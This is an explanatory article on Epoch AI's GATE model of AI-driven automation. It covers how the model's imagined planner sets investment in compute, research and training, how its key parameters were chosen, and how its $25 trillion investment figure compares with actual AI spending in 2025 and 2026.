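# Epoch AI's GATE model: how it sets investment in computing power, and whether critics find it realistic

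## What is GATE, and how does spending on AI raise output in it?

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, is a mathematical model of the world economy in which spending on artificial intelligence leads to the automation of human work. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks trends in AI, released it on 21 March 2025, along with a web page where anyone can change the assumptions and see how the results change. It is an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate economics, which links a physical process to an economy. In GATE, that process is computing. Researchers call the computing power that trains and runs AI systems "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

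Economists and AI researchers still disagree widely about how AI will affect growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe views ranging from the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American output by less than 2% over ten years to the belief that the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year. In *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, Epoch AI said it hoped a tool with explicit assumptions would make the debate more transparent.

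### Who built it, and what has happened to it since

Ege Erdil started the project and wrote the early prototype. Epoch AI also credits Andrei Potlogea with refining the economics and Tamay Besiroglu with coordinating the work, while Anson Ho, Jaime Sevilla and Matthew Barnett contributed to the parameter values, the engineering and the text. Erdil and Besiroglu had already reviewed the case that AI could speed up growth about tenfold in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). One of the main reasons they gave was that a workforce of AI systems can expand rapidly. GATE expresses much of that argument in equations and numbers.

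Less than a month after the release, half of this group (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) announced Mechanize, a start-up that makes training environments meant to help AI automate all work. Fortune reported that Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, planned to leave Epoch for Mechanize.

GATE has changed little. The interactive version was live in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). The documentation was still online in early December 2026, with the same main starting values as in March 2025. At launch, Epoch promised a technical paper on the model's predictions "in the near future", but none seems to have appeared. The closest thing to it is a June 2025 newsletter article by Potlogea and Ho. Looking back on the previous year, Epoch AI (2026) called GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation it knew of, but it left calibration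 against real data to "further work" and listed no new version among its plans.

Only a handful of collaborators have access to GATE's code, so most outsiders have only the web page and the published equations. In the February 2026 article, an Epoch AI writer described asking Claude Code, a coding agent, to rebuild the web page from the paper. The copy showed much slower growth than the original, so the exercise did not replicate the model. The writer suspected mistakes in the copy, which is plausible.

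### From spending to effective compute

The loop starts with the purchase of AI hardware. When a simulation begins, in 2025, a dollar buys enough hardware to perform about 10^18 FLOP a year, a figure Epoch AI based on the price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. More money buys more chips, but expanding the stock quickly costs extra, and 30% of the stock wears out every year.

Money can also go into research. Hardware research makes chips do more per dollar, but only those bought afterwards. Software research finds algorithms that reach the same result with fewer operations, so it also gets more out of chips already installed. GATE multiplies physical compute by the software improvement since 2025 and calls the product effective compute, so making algorithms twice as efficient doubles the effective compute of the same chips.

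Hardware efficiency initially grows 27.5% a year and software efficiency 70% a year. With the default exponent of 0.14, doubling the research budget raises the rate of improvement by only about a tenth, and progress gets harder as efficiency rises. The model caps hardware efficiency at 100,000 times its starting level and software efficiency at 10,000 times. Epoch AI describes the software cap as "highly speculative".

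Because GATE combines everything into one number, it treats a trick that makes an existing system cheaper to run the same way as a discovery that lets AI do something new. This is a drawback because either can happen without the other.

### Training and the share of tasks AI can do

Effective compute is used for training, which builds an AI system, and for inference, which runs the system to do work. In GATE, training determines which tasks AI can do.

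The model lines up all economically useful tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest, without specifying which real jobs sit where. An automation function then converts the size of the largest training run into a share of those tasks. It has a flat stretch, a climb and a second flat stretch:

- Up to about 10^30.5 effective FLOP, AI can do 10% of tasks.
- From there the share rises in a straight line against the power of ten, by roughly 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^33.5 it is 55%.
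- At 10^36.5 AI can do everything.

The largest training run at the start of the simulation uses 5×10^25 FLOP, Epoch's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra. Full automation therefore requires a training run almost eleven powers of ten larger.

These settings are estimates, not measurements of what AI can do. Epoch AI included the initial 10% so that running AI would have some economic value from the first year, and set it by working backwards from the share of world output that goes to running computers. The 10^36.5 comes from a 2020 study by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the compute needed for transformative AI by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. Epoch allows anything from 10^33 to 10^41, so the highest value is a hundred million times the lowest.

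Where the climb begins depends on a setting called the FLOP gap. This is the distance from that point to full automation, as a fraction of the distance from the initial training run to full automation. At zero, AI automates nothing new until it can automate everything, while at one, each increase in training beyond the initial run automates a little more. The default of 0.55 puts the climb in the last six of the eleven powers of ten.

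Epoch AI chose this value because a decade of growth at recent rates would add about five powers of ten to training compute, and other work expected substantial automation to be possible within a decade. It admits that the evidence is weak and suggests a range of 0.4 to 0.8. Across that range, the start of the climb falls from about 10^32 to about 10^28. Based on its experience with the model, Epoch lists the FLOP gap, the full-automation requirement, and the returns to hardware and software research among the settings that matter most, but it has yet to publish its planned sensitivity analysis.

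More inference can make up for less training. A system that works longer on a problem, or tries many answers and keeps the best, can manage tasks that would otherwise require a bigger system. By default, a hundredfold increase in inference has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training, up to a limit of 100,000 times more inference, equivalent to about 300 times more training. The thresholds above apply after this adjustment, so the climb begins when the actual training run reaches about 10^28, some two hundred times its initial size, and ends at about 10^34.

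### Inference and digital workers

An AI system that can do a task still needs enough hardware to do it at scale. GATE measures how much work the available hardware supports in digital workers, meaning the number of people it would take to do what the AI systems assigned to a task are doing. The model calculates this number by dividing the compute running on the task by the compute needed to match one human worker for a year.

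That requirement rises from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. Epoch AI based the low figure on early software for recognising printed characters, at about twenty characters a second. For the high figure, it multiplied an estimate of the human brain's computation by 10 to 100, reasoning that the brain is unusually efficient. Either figure could be a hundred times too high or too low.

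At the start the world has 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI. If all of it went to the easiest task it would supply ten trillion digital workers; on the hardest it would supply ten thousand, in a world with 3.6 billion human workers. So even if somebody handed this economy a finished system that could do every job, output would not take off until the stock of compute had grown enormously. (Actual data centres have since grown a great deal. In October 2026 Epoch AI argued that the buildout could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.)

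Using a system with less training than a task needs also increases the compute required to run each digital worker. If the task needs ten times the training the system has received, running it takes a hundred times the minimum compute. More training reduces this requirement, but compute used for training can't run digital workers that year, so GATE has to balance the two. Once all tasks are automated, training falls to zero because it has almost no other purpose in GATE. Epoch AI considers this unrealistic and says the model's predictions are probably poor near and after full automation.

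### How output rises, and what holds it back

On an automated task, digital and human workers add up one for one. On the rest there are only humans. GATE combines the labour on all tasks with ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, to get gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. With the default shares for capital and labour the formula is

Y = A × K^0.35 × ( ∫ xᵢ^ρ di )^(0.65/ρ)

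where Y is output, K is capital, xᵢ is the labour on task i, and the integral runs over all tasks. A is the general level of productivity. Everything interesting happens in ρ (rho), which says how well plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. GATE only permits negative values, and these make tasks complements: a restaurant with a thousand waiters and one cook serves few dinners. Economists know the consequence as the Baumol effect, in which the activities that resist automation limit the whole and become more valuable as everything else gets cheap.

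Epoch AI illustrates this with ρ = −0.5. Suppose labour is spread evenly over all tasks, then becomes unlimited on a third of them. Those tasks drop out of the integral because a negative power of an infinite number is zero. This leaves two thirds of the integral, and raising 2/3 to the power −2 gives 2.25. Epoch says that output is multiplied by only 2.25, but this is strictly the increase in the combined labour input. If capital stays the same, the formula multiplies output by about 1.7.

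The default is ρ = −0.65, a slightly tighter bottleneck. Epoch took it from estimates of substitution in the aggregate economy, as there is little evidence on how tasks combine. A lot also depends on what happens to displaced people. By default they move at once, and without cost, to the tasks that AI cannot yet do, which loosens the bottleneck. An optional setting keeps everybody in their original task. Neither is realistic, as Epoch acknowledges, but they mark the two extremes. With capital held fixed and unlimited digital workers on every automated task, the formula gives these multiples of the output of an economy without automation:

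| Share of tasks automated | Output if displaced workers stay put | Output if they move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| Half | 2 times | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 45 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 2,000 times |

These are upper limits, because digital workers are never unlimited and cost the most on hard tasks. In the table, automating the first half of tasks raises output rather little and nearly all of the gain comes from the last tenth, so GATE's large effects depend on AI eventually doing practically all work. Someone who thinks humans will always do 10% of tasks would therefore expect a much smaller rise in output than the default settings produce, even if they accept every other number in the model.

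Investment in capital also raises output, but when all labour is human, each additional machine adds less than the one before, because there are no additional people to work with it. When AI can do every task, investment can also increase labour by adding digital workers, and doubling both labour and capital doubles output.

An imagined planner then divides part of the extra output among chips, research and ordinary capital, and the cycle repeats with a larger budget. In Epoch AI's simulations, the world economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year during automation, with the sharpest acceleration towards the end of that period.

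### What the loop leaves out

GATE holds A, the general level of productivity, constant. The only technical progress in the model is in AI hardware and software, so it leaves out better medicines, materials and management, and the possibility that AI might speed up research into them. Epoch AI expects that including these would make growth even faster. It would also make the model much harder to solve, because if AI improves other technology and the extra output funds more AI, growth becomes infinite in a finite time under many settings.

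By contrast, GATE's treatment of physical work makes output rise sooner. Its tasks include manual jobs, and a digital worker can take over any of them given enough compute, without needing a robot. In the model, replacing a plumber differs from replacing an accountant only in the number of FLOP required. Epoch AI concedes that real systems will probably need robotic equipment, and lists this assumption among the causes of some unrealistic results. Robots would require their own investment and factories, with further delays, so output would rise later than it does in the model. GATE also assumes that there will always be enough training data, including for skills that a system could learn only by handling real objects.

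## How does the model decide how much to invest, and in what?

In GATE, a social planner, an imagined decision-maker, runs the whole world economy in place of companies, banks and governments. Each year the planner divides gross world product between consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware, hardware research and software research, and divides effective compute between training and inference. Consumption benefits people at once, while the other four uses of output bring benefits later. Training also brings benefits later, whereas inference does work in the current year, so deciding how much to train is partly a decision about saving.

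### Why there is a planner instead of a market

Epoch chose a planner mainly to make the model easier to understand and solve. To model markets, it would have had to decide how AI companies compete, how much power they have over prices, and when they would hold back a new system or rush it out. It regards the planner's choices as a benchmark for an economy with few frictions, and as a possible forecast if the most important markets turn out to be competitive. The drawback is that GATE has no prices, wages or interest rates to compare with real ones.

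Research aside, a planner and a market would arrive at the same result if markets are sufficiently complete, according to Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch. This roughly means that people can trade everything that matters to them, including claims on future income. Research is an exception because other companies can often use a discovery without paying for it. The planner counts the benefit to those companies, but a company setting its own research budget does not. Epoch added an optional setting, the research wedge, to account for this difference.

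### How the planner compares present and future consumption

The planner maximises the welfare of a representative household, a single imagined household that stands for everyone. How people share the output therefore makes no difference. Welfare is

W = ∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

where c is consumption per person in year t and n is population growth, 0.25% a year by default. The fraction converts consumption into utility, the exponential term reduces the weight of later years, and the integral adds up all years from 2025 onwards. Population growth offsets a little of the discounting because more people will be there to consume.

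The discount rate, β (beta), is 5% a year. Epoch AI picked it as a round number within the 3% to 7% range that developed countries tend to use, and also cited a recommendation of 3.5%. But those rates are for cost-benefit analysis. They apply to sums of money and usually already account for people getting richer. In GATE, β applies to utility, and η separately accounts for rising incomes. The default planner therefore probably discounts the future more heavily than the governments Epoch took as a guide. β would have to be about 2% for the planner to discount money at 5% a year while consumption grows by 2% a year.

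The curvature of utility, η (eta), determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, an extra dollar adds only 37% as much utility once consumption has doubled, and 3.5% as much once it has risen tenfold. Any value above 1 also gives utility an upper limit. At the default, doubling consumption brings 27% of the gain that infinite consumption would, and a tenfold rise brings 65%. The planner therefore has more to gain from reaching the first tenfold increase sooner than from making the eventual increase larger.

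Epoch AI calls η "relative risk aversion" because in this formula it also describes how much people dislike gambles. GATE's default settings contain no risk, so η matters only for the timing of consumption. Economists usually measure this effect with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is how readily people move consumption from one year to another when the return on saving changes. In the formula, η is one divided by this elasticity.

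Epoch AI based its value of η largely on a survey of such measurements. *Cross-country heterogeneity in intertemporal substitution* (Havranek, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) collects 2,735 estimates from 169 studies covering 104 countries. Epoch started from the survey's American average of 0.594, which implies an η of about 1.7. (It attributes this average to 1,429 studies, but that must be the number of estimates.) The survey also found that households in rich countries shift more of their consumption over time. Because people in GATE become much richer, Epoch lowered η to 1.5, a value that also appears in a well-known model of American business cycles. The actual default is 1.45, and Epoch doesn't explain the difference. GATE keeps η constant however rich people become, although the reason for lowering it seems to apply more strongly as incomes rise.

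### The return an investment must earn

Suppose the planner takes a dollar out of consumption this year and invests it at a return of r, so that 1 + r dollars are available next year. Each of those dollars counts for less than a dollar today. The discount rate takes off β, and if consumption per person has grown by g in the meantime, each dollar also adds less utility by about η × g. The investment breaks even when

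r = β + η × g

The planner takes up anything that earns more and turns down anything that earns less. (The formula is exact over short intervals and approximate over a year. Population growth drops out because the additional people also have to share the proceeds.)

If consumption grows by 3% a year, an investment must earn 5% + 1.45 × 3%, or about 9%. At 20% growth it must earn 34%, and at 30% growth nearly 49%. Expecting to be rich therefore discourages saving, just as a student who expects a high salary may save little. The world as a whole can't borrow against its future income, but it can consume more now by not replacing factories as they wear out.

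AI still attracts investment in GATE because its return can be even higher. Potlogea and Ho say the planner is willing to spend early because workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year in total, and AI would capture much of that after full automation. The figure is also a rough estimate of what a second workforce of the same size would add to output. This matters because the planner counts everybody's consumption, so moving wages from people to machines is not in itself a gain.

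On that basis, having full automation a month earlier is worth about $4 trillion. If full automation is ten years away and consumption grows by 3% a year until then, the planner would pay up to $1.6 trillion today to have it a month earlier. If consumption grows by 20% a year, the planner would pay at most about $140 billion. This is only an illustration, since labour would be worth more in a richer world, but it shows how strongly η discourages early investment and how valuable earlier automation is even so.

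As the planner invests more, the best opportunities run out, so the return on the next dollar falls. Investing more also reduces consumption today, which makes its later growth steeper and raises the required return. The planner increases each kind of investment until the return on the next dollar equals the required return.

Ordinary capital initially earns well below the required return. GATE starts with $450 trillion of ordinary capital and $110 trillion of annual output. At the default capital share of 0.35, an extra dollar of capital adds about 8.6 cents of output a year. Depreciation takes 6.5 cents, leaving a return of roughly 2%, which is below the required return even if consumption doesn't grow. The planner therefore has a reason to let ordinary capital shrink at first.

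In Epoch AI's simulations, substantial resources moved from conventional capital to chip factories and data centres. Epoch AI attributed this to the immense incentive to speed up automation. The low starting return on conventional capital also encourages the shift. That return rises as digital workers increase output, and would be about 11% if output doubled while capital stayed the same.

### Research on software and hardware

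Within AI, the planner can buy machines or pay for research that makes computing more efficient. The same equation describes hardware and software research:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × E^(−φ) × R^λ

E is the current level of efficiency and R is the research budget. Epoch set θ (theta) so that the equation matches the observed rates of progress in the first year. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra spending speeds up progress. Its default is 0.14 for both kinds of research, so spending ten times as much speeds up progress by 38%, and spending a hundred times as much almost doubles the rate.

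Epoch AI derived the 0.14 from an estimate for a single chess program, Stockfish, which had by far the best data. The estimate put the effect of additional researchers at about 0.4, and Epoch multiplied this by 0.35 to allow for price effects, since a larger budget doesn't buy proportionally more research. Epoch also uses 0.14 for chips, although designing chips has little in common with writing a chess program.

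The exponent φ (phi) makes progress harder as efficiency rises. Each technology also slows down as it approaches its cap, because GATE multiplies the growth rate by the share of the distance to the cap remaining, measured in powers of ten. With software capped at 10,000 times its starting efficiency, a hundredfold improvement covers half the distance and halves the growth rate, in addition to the effect of φ.

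It is unclear how strong the effect of φ should be. Epoch got its values, 0.32 for software and about 0.08 for hardware, by dividing the 0.4 for researchers by the measured returns to research. Dividing the 0.14 for money instead would have given about 0.11 and 0.03. This makes a considerable difference for software, which starts out improving by 70% a year. After a hundredfold improvement, the higher value has software improving by 8% a year on the original budget, or 15% on a budget a hundred times larger. With the lower value, the rates are 21% and 40%.

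Software research still has a big advantage, because it also improves the machines already installed. At the start, doubling the software budget costs an extra $5 billion a year and raises annual software progress from 70% to about 77%. Software also doesn't wear out. Faster progress is worth more when the world has more hardware, so buying machines makes software research more attractive.

Unlike better software, better chip designs only help machines bought afterwards, so the value of hardware research depends on how much the planner will buy. This difference is limited because 30% of hardware wears out each year, leaving only about a third of today's machines after three years. Golub considered the distinction central to how investment develops over time, and knew of no earlier economic model that made it.

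### The rising price of buying hardware quickly

GATE charges the planner adjustment costs for expanding the hardware stock in a hurry. If x is the computing capacity added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the average price per unit, relative to the normal price, is

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x

The 4 is the default cost exponent, the 2 is a timescale in years, and the 8 is their product. The price of the last unit rises even faster, as (1 + 2x)^3, and the decision to buy a little more depends on that price.

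| Hardware added in a year, as a share of the stock | Change in the stock after 30% wears out | Average price per unit | Price of the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20% | 1.3 times normal | 1.7 times normal |
| 30% | none | 2.3 times | 4.1 times |
| 50% | +20% | 3.75 times | 8 times |
| 100% | +70% | 10 times | 27 times |

Just maintaining the current stock therefore costs more than twice the normal price. At high rates of expansion, total cost rises with roughly the fourth power of the amount added, so doubling that amount multiplies the cost by about sixteen.

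Adjustment costs are mild for ordinary capital, since doubling the stock in a year raises the average price to only 1.5 times normal. Epoch AI says that investing an amount equal to the whole stock in one year would lose around 70% of the money to these costs, but its formula gives a loss of about 27%. Epoch AI seems to have confused the share lost with the share that remains.

Epoch AI made hardware costs steep because chipmaking depends on specialised machines, materials and factories that are hard to expand. It based the two-year timescale on data from 635 chip factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. It chose the exponent by judgement, assuming that costs should be much steeper than the quadratic ones it uses for ordinary capital, and settled on 4 from a range of 3 to 5. Golub called the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial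 and asked for a clearer rationale, though he also thought that writing down a formula gave people something useful to argue about.

The extra cost depends on added computing capacity rather than the number of chips, which doesn't match the explanation about factories very well. If chips become twice as fast, a factory making as many as before adds twice the capacity, and this counts as a faster expansion in the formula even though the factory hasn't grown. A given amount of new compute does still become cheaper as chips improve.

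GATE's starting values also make the extra costs large from the beginning. The initial 10^28 FLOP a year would cost only $10 billion at the normal price of $1 per 10^18 FLOP a year, but Epoch AI puts actual spending on computing hardware at $200 billion a year, based on what the major AI companies spent in 2024. If 10^28 is the whole starting stock, $200 billion would add about 130% to it in the first year, at roughly sixteen times the normal price. The mismatch probably arises because Epoch cut its estimate of the stock by a factor of ten, on the grounds that much of the world's hardware was unavailable for AI, but didn't make a similar cut to spending.

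### How the computer finds the best path

No formula gives the planner's best choices, so a computer has to search for them. GATE works in one-year steps, each with five free choices, because the shares of output must add up to 100%, as must the shares of compute. The web page normally shows 80 years, but the computer optimises over 160. Otherwise the planner would stop investing as the 80th year approached, because nothing after it would count. By the 160th year, discounting has reduced the weight of utility to about one two-thousandth, and Epoch found that extending the period further made almost no difference.

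The model searches for the 800 numbers that produce the highest welfare. It starts with a guess, calculates the resulting welfare, and works out how a small change in each number would affect it. It then shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that raises welfare most, and repeats the process until the improvements become negligible or it reaches a set limit. AI developers use this method, called gradient descent, to train neural networks. Epoch AI uses it only for the main divisions of output and compute. Formulas then assign inference compute and human workers to individual tasks.

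The planner sets the whole path in a single plan, with perfect foresight. By default, the planner knows in 2025 how much compute every task will require and is certain that AI will eventually be able to do them all. An optional uncertainty add-on removes some of this knowledge.

Gradient descent can stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but worse than a very different one. To catch this, GATE also solves a simpler version of the problem, with one set of choices for each phase of automation, and checks that the simpler solution doesn't produce higher welfare. As another check, GATE changes the utility formula at very high levels of consumption, where the usual curve is so flat that it gives the search little guidance. Epoch AI warns that even with these checks, results can become unreliable for some settings, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising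 result persists.

The search can set first-year investment at any level. Epoch AI acknowledges that the planner's early investments can therefore be quite different from what the world actually spends.

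## How much does GATE invest, and how does Epoch explain the gap with real spending?

Epoch AI has published three figures for AI investment in GATE. In its March 2025 launch post, it wrote that investment in the supply of compute may exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times the level at the time. It also wrote there that with the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. In June 2025, Potlogea and Ho reported $25 trillion for 2025, or 24% of world output.

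The 10% figure is lower partly because it covers only the supply of compute, while the other two cover AI development as a whole, including research. Epoch has not explained the rise from 20% to 24%. The default settings may have changed, since Epoch AI's technical paper gives two different default values each for world output, the software cap and the software research budget.

GATE's starting values for actual spending are $200 billion a year on AI hardware, $100 billion on hardware research and $5 billion on software research. The planner's $25 trillion is 125 times the AI hardware figure and about 80 times all three combined.

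The gap in hardware is much smaller than the gap in dollars, because GATE makes rapid expansion expensive. If all $25 trillion went on hardware, the adjustment-cost formula implies that it would add about 545% to the initial stock in a year, while $200 billion would add about 130%. The $25 trillion is 125 times as much money but would buy only about four times as much hardware, at an average of about 460 times the normal price. If the starting stock were ten times larger, as Epoch AI estimated before scaling the figure down, the same money would buy between five and six times as much.

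### The growth forecast

In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho consider this "extremely unlikely" and call the model's early growth far too aggressive to be plausible. They were also surprised by how little automation such fast growth required. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks.

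This seems to conflict with GATE's bottlenecks, which keep the gains from early automation fairly small. With capital held fixed and displaced workers free to move, raising the share of automated tasks from 10% to 30% can increase output by at most 51%. That is about 4% a year if spread over ten years, or 23% a year over two. The very high growth rates thus depend heavily on how fast the planner automates, and it can only automate that fast by investing trillions of dollars immediately.

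### What bringing automation forward is worth

Potlogea and Ho explain the investment mainly by the $50 trillion a year that workers earn worldwide. For the mathematics, they refer to an appendix to *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), where Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI calculated how much consumption a household would give up every year to have automation arrive in 20 years instead of 30.

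The calculation assumes that consumption stays at a constant level c until year T, when automation makes it infinite. Because utility has an upper limit, infinite consumption simply puts the household at that limit. Welfare then depends on how far the household falls short of it in each year of waiting:

V = −( d⁰ + d¹ + … + dᵀ ) × c^(−γ)

Here d is the weight on each successive year, 0.98 for a discount rate of 2%, and γ (gamma) is a measure of curvature, which the report sets at 1. The household would be equally happy with a consumption of c₁ until year T₁ or c₂ until year T₂ if

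c₁ / c₂ = ( (1 − d^(T₁+1)) / (1 − d^(T₂+1)) )^(1/γ)

After discounting, waiting until year 30 counts as about 23.3 years of falling short, and waiting until year 20 counts as 17.3. The second figure is 0.74 of the first, so the household would give up 26% of its consumption in every year of the shorter wait. The report's estimate for the United States is about $4.7 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of American output and close to the share that GATE's planner invests.

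Assuming infinite consumption makes little difference. If automation raised consumption only tenfold, the household would still give up 24%, compared with 26%. The discount rate and the curvature parameter γ matter more. Using GATE's 5% discount rate alone would reduce the sacrifice to 17%. However, γ corresponds to GATE's η minus one, so the default η of 1.45 means a γ of 0.45, and using both of GATE's values raises the sacrifice to 34%.

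A more serious limitation is that the calculation gives only the maximum the household would be willing to pay. It doesn't show that spending $4.7 trillion a year would bring automation forward by ten years, or at all. GATE estimates that effect with its equations for chips, research and training, so the case for investing $25 trillion depends on those equations as much as on the value of labour. The report describes its assumptions as aggressive and offers the result as an illustration.

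### The research wedge

Epoch AI built two optional settings into GATE that should make the planner invest less. One, the research wedge, allows for benefits that go to other companies. It can take any value from 2 to 20, with a default of 8. According to Epoch AI's paper, a planner with a wedge of 8 plans as if each research budget were an eighth of its real size. The model then carries out the plan with the true returns, so research goes better than the planner expected year after year, but the planner never learns from this or changes the plan.

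When Potlogea and Ho set the wedge to 10, investment in 2025 barely changed. One reason is that the wedge applies only to research and doesn't directly reduce the return on buying hardware, which probably accounts for most of the investment.

The wedge may also be weaker than it sounds. Research in GATE has such steeply diminishing returns that a budget ten times smaller still produces 72% of the progress. If the model divides the budget by 10, the planner underestimates the effect of research by only 28%. A company that collected a tenth of the benefits would see its return fall by 90%. (Elsewhere in the paper, Epoch AI says that the planner underestimates the returns by the full factor, so it is unclear which version the code uses.)

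The wedge does not account for a similar problem with training. Epoch AI's paper compares training to research because a trained model can run in any number of copies without further training. If competitors can imitate the model or learn from it, the company that paid for the training doesn't collect the full benefit of that spending either.

### Doubt about how far automation can go

The uncertainty add-on has a much larger effect. With it, the planner is no longer certain that full automation is possible and considers several possible automation functions. Each false function matches the true one up to some share of tasks, then stays flat however much compute the planner adds. The planner gives each function a probability, chooses the plan with the best expected result, and discards a function once AI has automated more tasks than that function allows. The true function always reaches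 100% of tasks, but the planner doesn't know this in advance.

Potlogea and Ho tried a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it goes all the way, while keeping the wedge at 10. AI investment in 2025 fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, or some $16 trillion. They didn't give a result for uncertainty alone, but since the wedge by itself did so little, uncertainty probably accounts for most of the fall. (In its review of 2025, Epoch AI mentioned a share of over a fifth even under uncertainty, presumably with other settings or in a later year.)

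A 50% chance that AI never gets past 30% of tasks reduces investment by little more than a third. One reason is that the planner still knows much that real investors have to guess. It knows that AI will at least triple the share of tasks it can do, and how much compute that will take. It also knows how much compute full automation would take, if it is possible, whereas Epoch AI's own range for that amount spans a factor of a hundred million.

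Potlogea and Ho also ran a simulation with both add-ons and with workers unable to change tasks. In that simulation, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth still exceeded 30% a year around full automation.

### Epoch's other explanations

When it launched GATE, Epoch AI said the 20% figure was partly due to the model leaving out robots. It recommended using the results only as a qualitative description of how AI might develop, not as precise predictions.

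Potlogea and Ho consider several possible reasons why real investors behave so differently from the planner. Investors may expect regulation to slow the adoption of AI, or governments to tax away unusually high profits. Investors also can't be sure what it will cost to automate physical work. They may dislike bets with unknown odds, expect the future to resemble the past, or follow what other investors are doing. GATE may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho say they can't identify the main reason.

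Unlike the planner, an investor counts only profits, and competing AI companies could pass much of the gain on to their customers by cutting prices. GATE leaves out market power and competition, which Epoch AI's paper lists as a limitation, and the research wedge corrects for only a small part of this.

Epoch AI later gave a more concrete explanation in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025), writing that GATE "(dubiously) predicts" that investing $25 trillion immediately is optimal. Epoch AI argues that investors who are unsure of the returns will expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the results before they continue. It notes that investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

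Each step also takes longer than the last, because larger investments require things that take longer to build. The article gives these estimates for a single AI company:

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Time from plan to use |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
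| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On these figures, every tenfold increase adds about a year. A trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030 if OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing at its recent pace, but the added time would delay it until about 2035.

GATE has no such delays. Its adjustment costs make fast expansion expensive, but a planner who pays enough can have almost any amount of hardware the following year. The lack of delays also weakens the uncertainty add-on, because the planner quickly finds out whether automation has continued, while real investors may have to wait years. The article acknowledges that lead times are uncertain. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, though one to two years is more typical.

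Lead times seem to deserve more weight than most of the other explanations because they would apply even to a planner who wanted to spend $25 trillion and had the money. But they don't show how much investment would be right, and nobody has published a version of GATE that includes them.

### Is the world investing too little?

Despite these doubts, Potlogea and Ho regard the simulations as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They argue that if GATE is even close to right, current spending is too cautious and fears of a bubble are misplaced. They add that the harm AI development might do to others, which GATE leaves out, could count against spending more.

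Epoch also points out that critics disagree about which way GATE errs. Some economists object that it leaves out robots, market power and the slow spread of new technology, while some AI researchers find it too conservative because it doesn't allow AI systems to improve their own software at an explosive rate or speed up progress in other technologies. But these errors don't necessarily cancel out, and for first-year investment they probably don't. GATE's omission of robots and construction delays bears directly on whether spending $25 trillion at once makes sense.

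Another weakness of the argument is that the investment is worthwhile in the simulation because extraordinary growth follows, including the 23% in 2027 that Potlogea and Ho themselves reject. Someone who expects AI to raise output more slowly has much less reason to accept the $25 trillion. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that somewhat higher spending would have been worthwhile. A tenth of the planner's investment under uncertainty would still be about $1.6 trillion a year, eight times GATE's figure for actual hardware spending. But it is hard to say whether the right correction is a tenth or a hundredth.

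### Actual spending in 2025 and 2026

Real investment has grown very fast since GATE came out. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent $410 billion on capital investments in 2025 and planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, up 77%, according to a Financial Times count cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected to invest $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027. Alphabet's expected investment for 2026 alone is nearly as much as GATE's starting figure for the whole world.

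These totals include spending outside the United States and some that has little to do with AI. They are still a useful comparison because Epoch AI based the $200 billion on similar figures for 2024. In 2025, the four companies invested about a sixtieth of the $25 trillion that GATE's planner chose for that year.

The research firm TS Lombard forecast $800 billion of worldwide spending on AI and data centres in 2026, as Roeloffs (2026) reported in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*. This is about 0.7% of world output, using GATE's figure of $110 trillion, compared with 24% in GATE's default simulation. If spending kept rising by 77% a year, it would take about six years to reach $25 trillion. Epoch AI's own trend-based forecasts are far lower than GATE's. *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects investments of over $100 billion for training the most advanced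 systems in 2030, though this covers only part of AI spending.

The shares are higher for the United States, which accounts for over 80% of TS Lombard's total, but estimates differ according to what they include:

- TS Lombard's forecast for AI and data centres comes to about 2% of American GDP in 2026.
- Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, also arrived at about 2% for the first quarter, by comparing the $150 billion of capital spending by five cloud companies with American GDP.
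- Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives 1.4% for all computing infrastructure in the first quarter, up from 0.7% before the boom.
- The AI-related part of that infrastructure was only about 0.8% of GDP, according to Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*.

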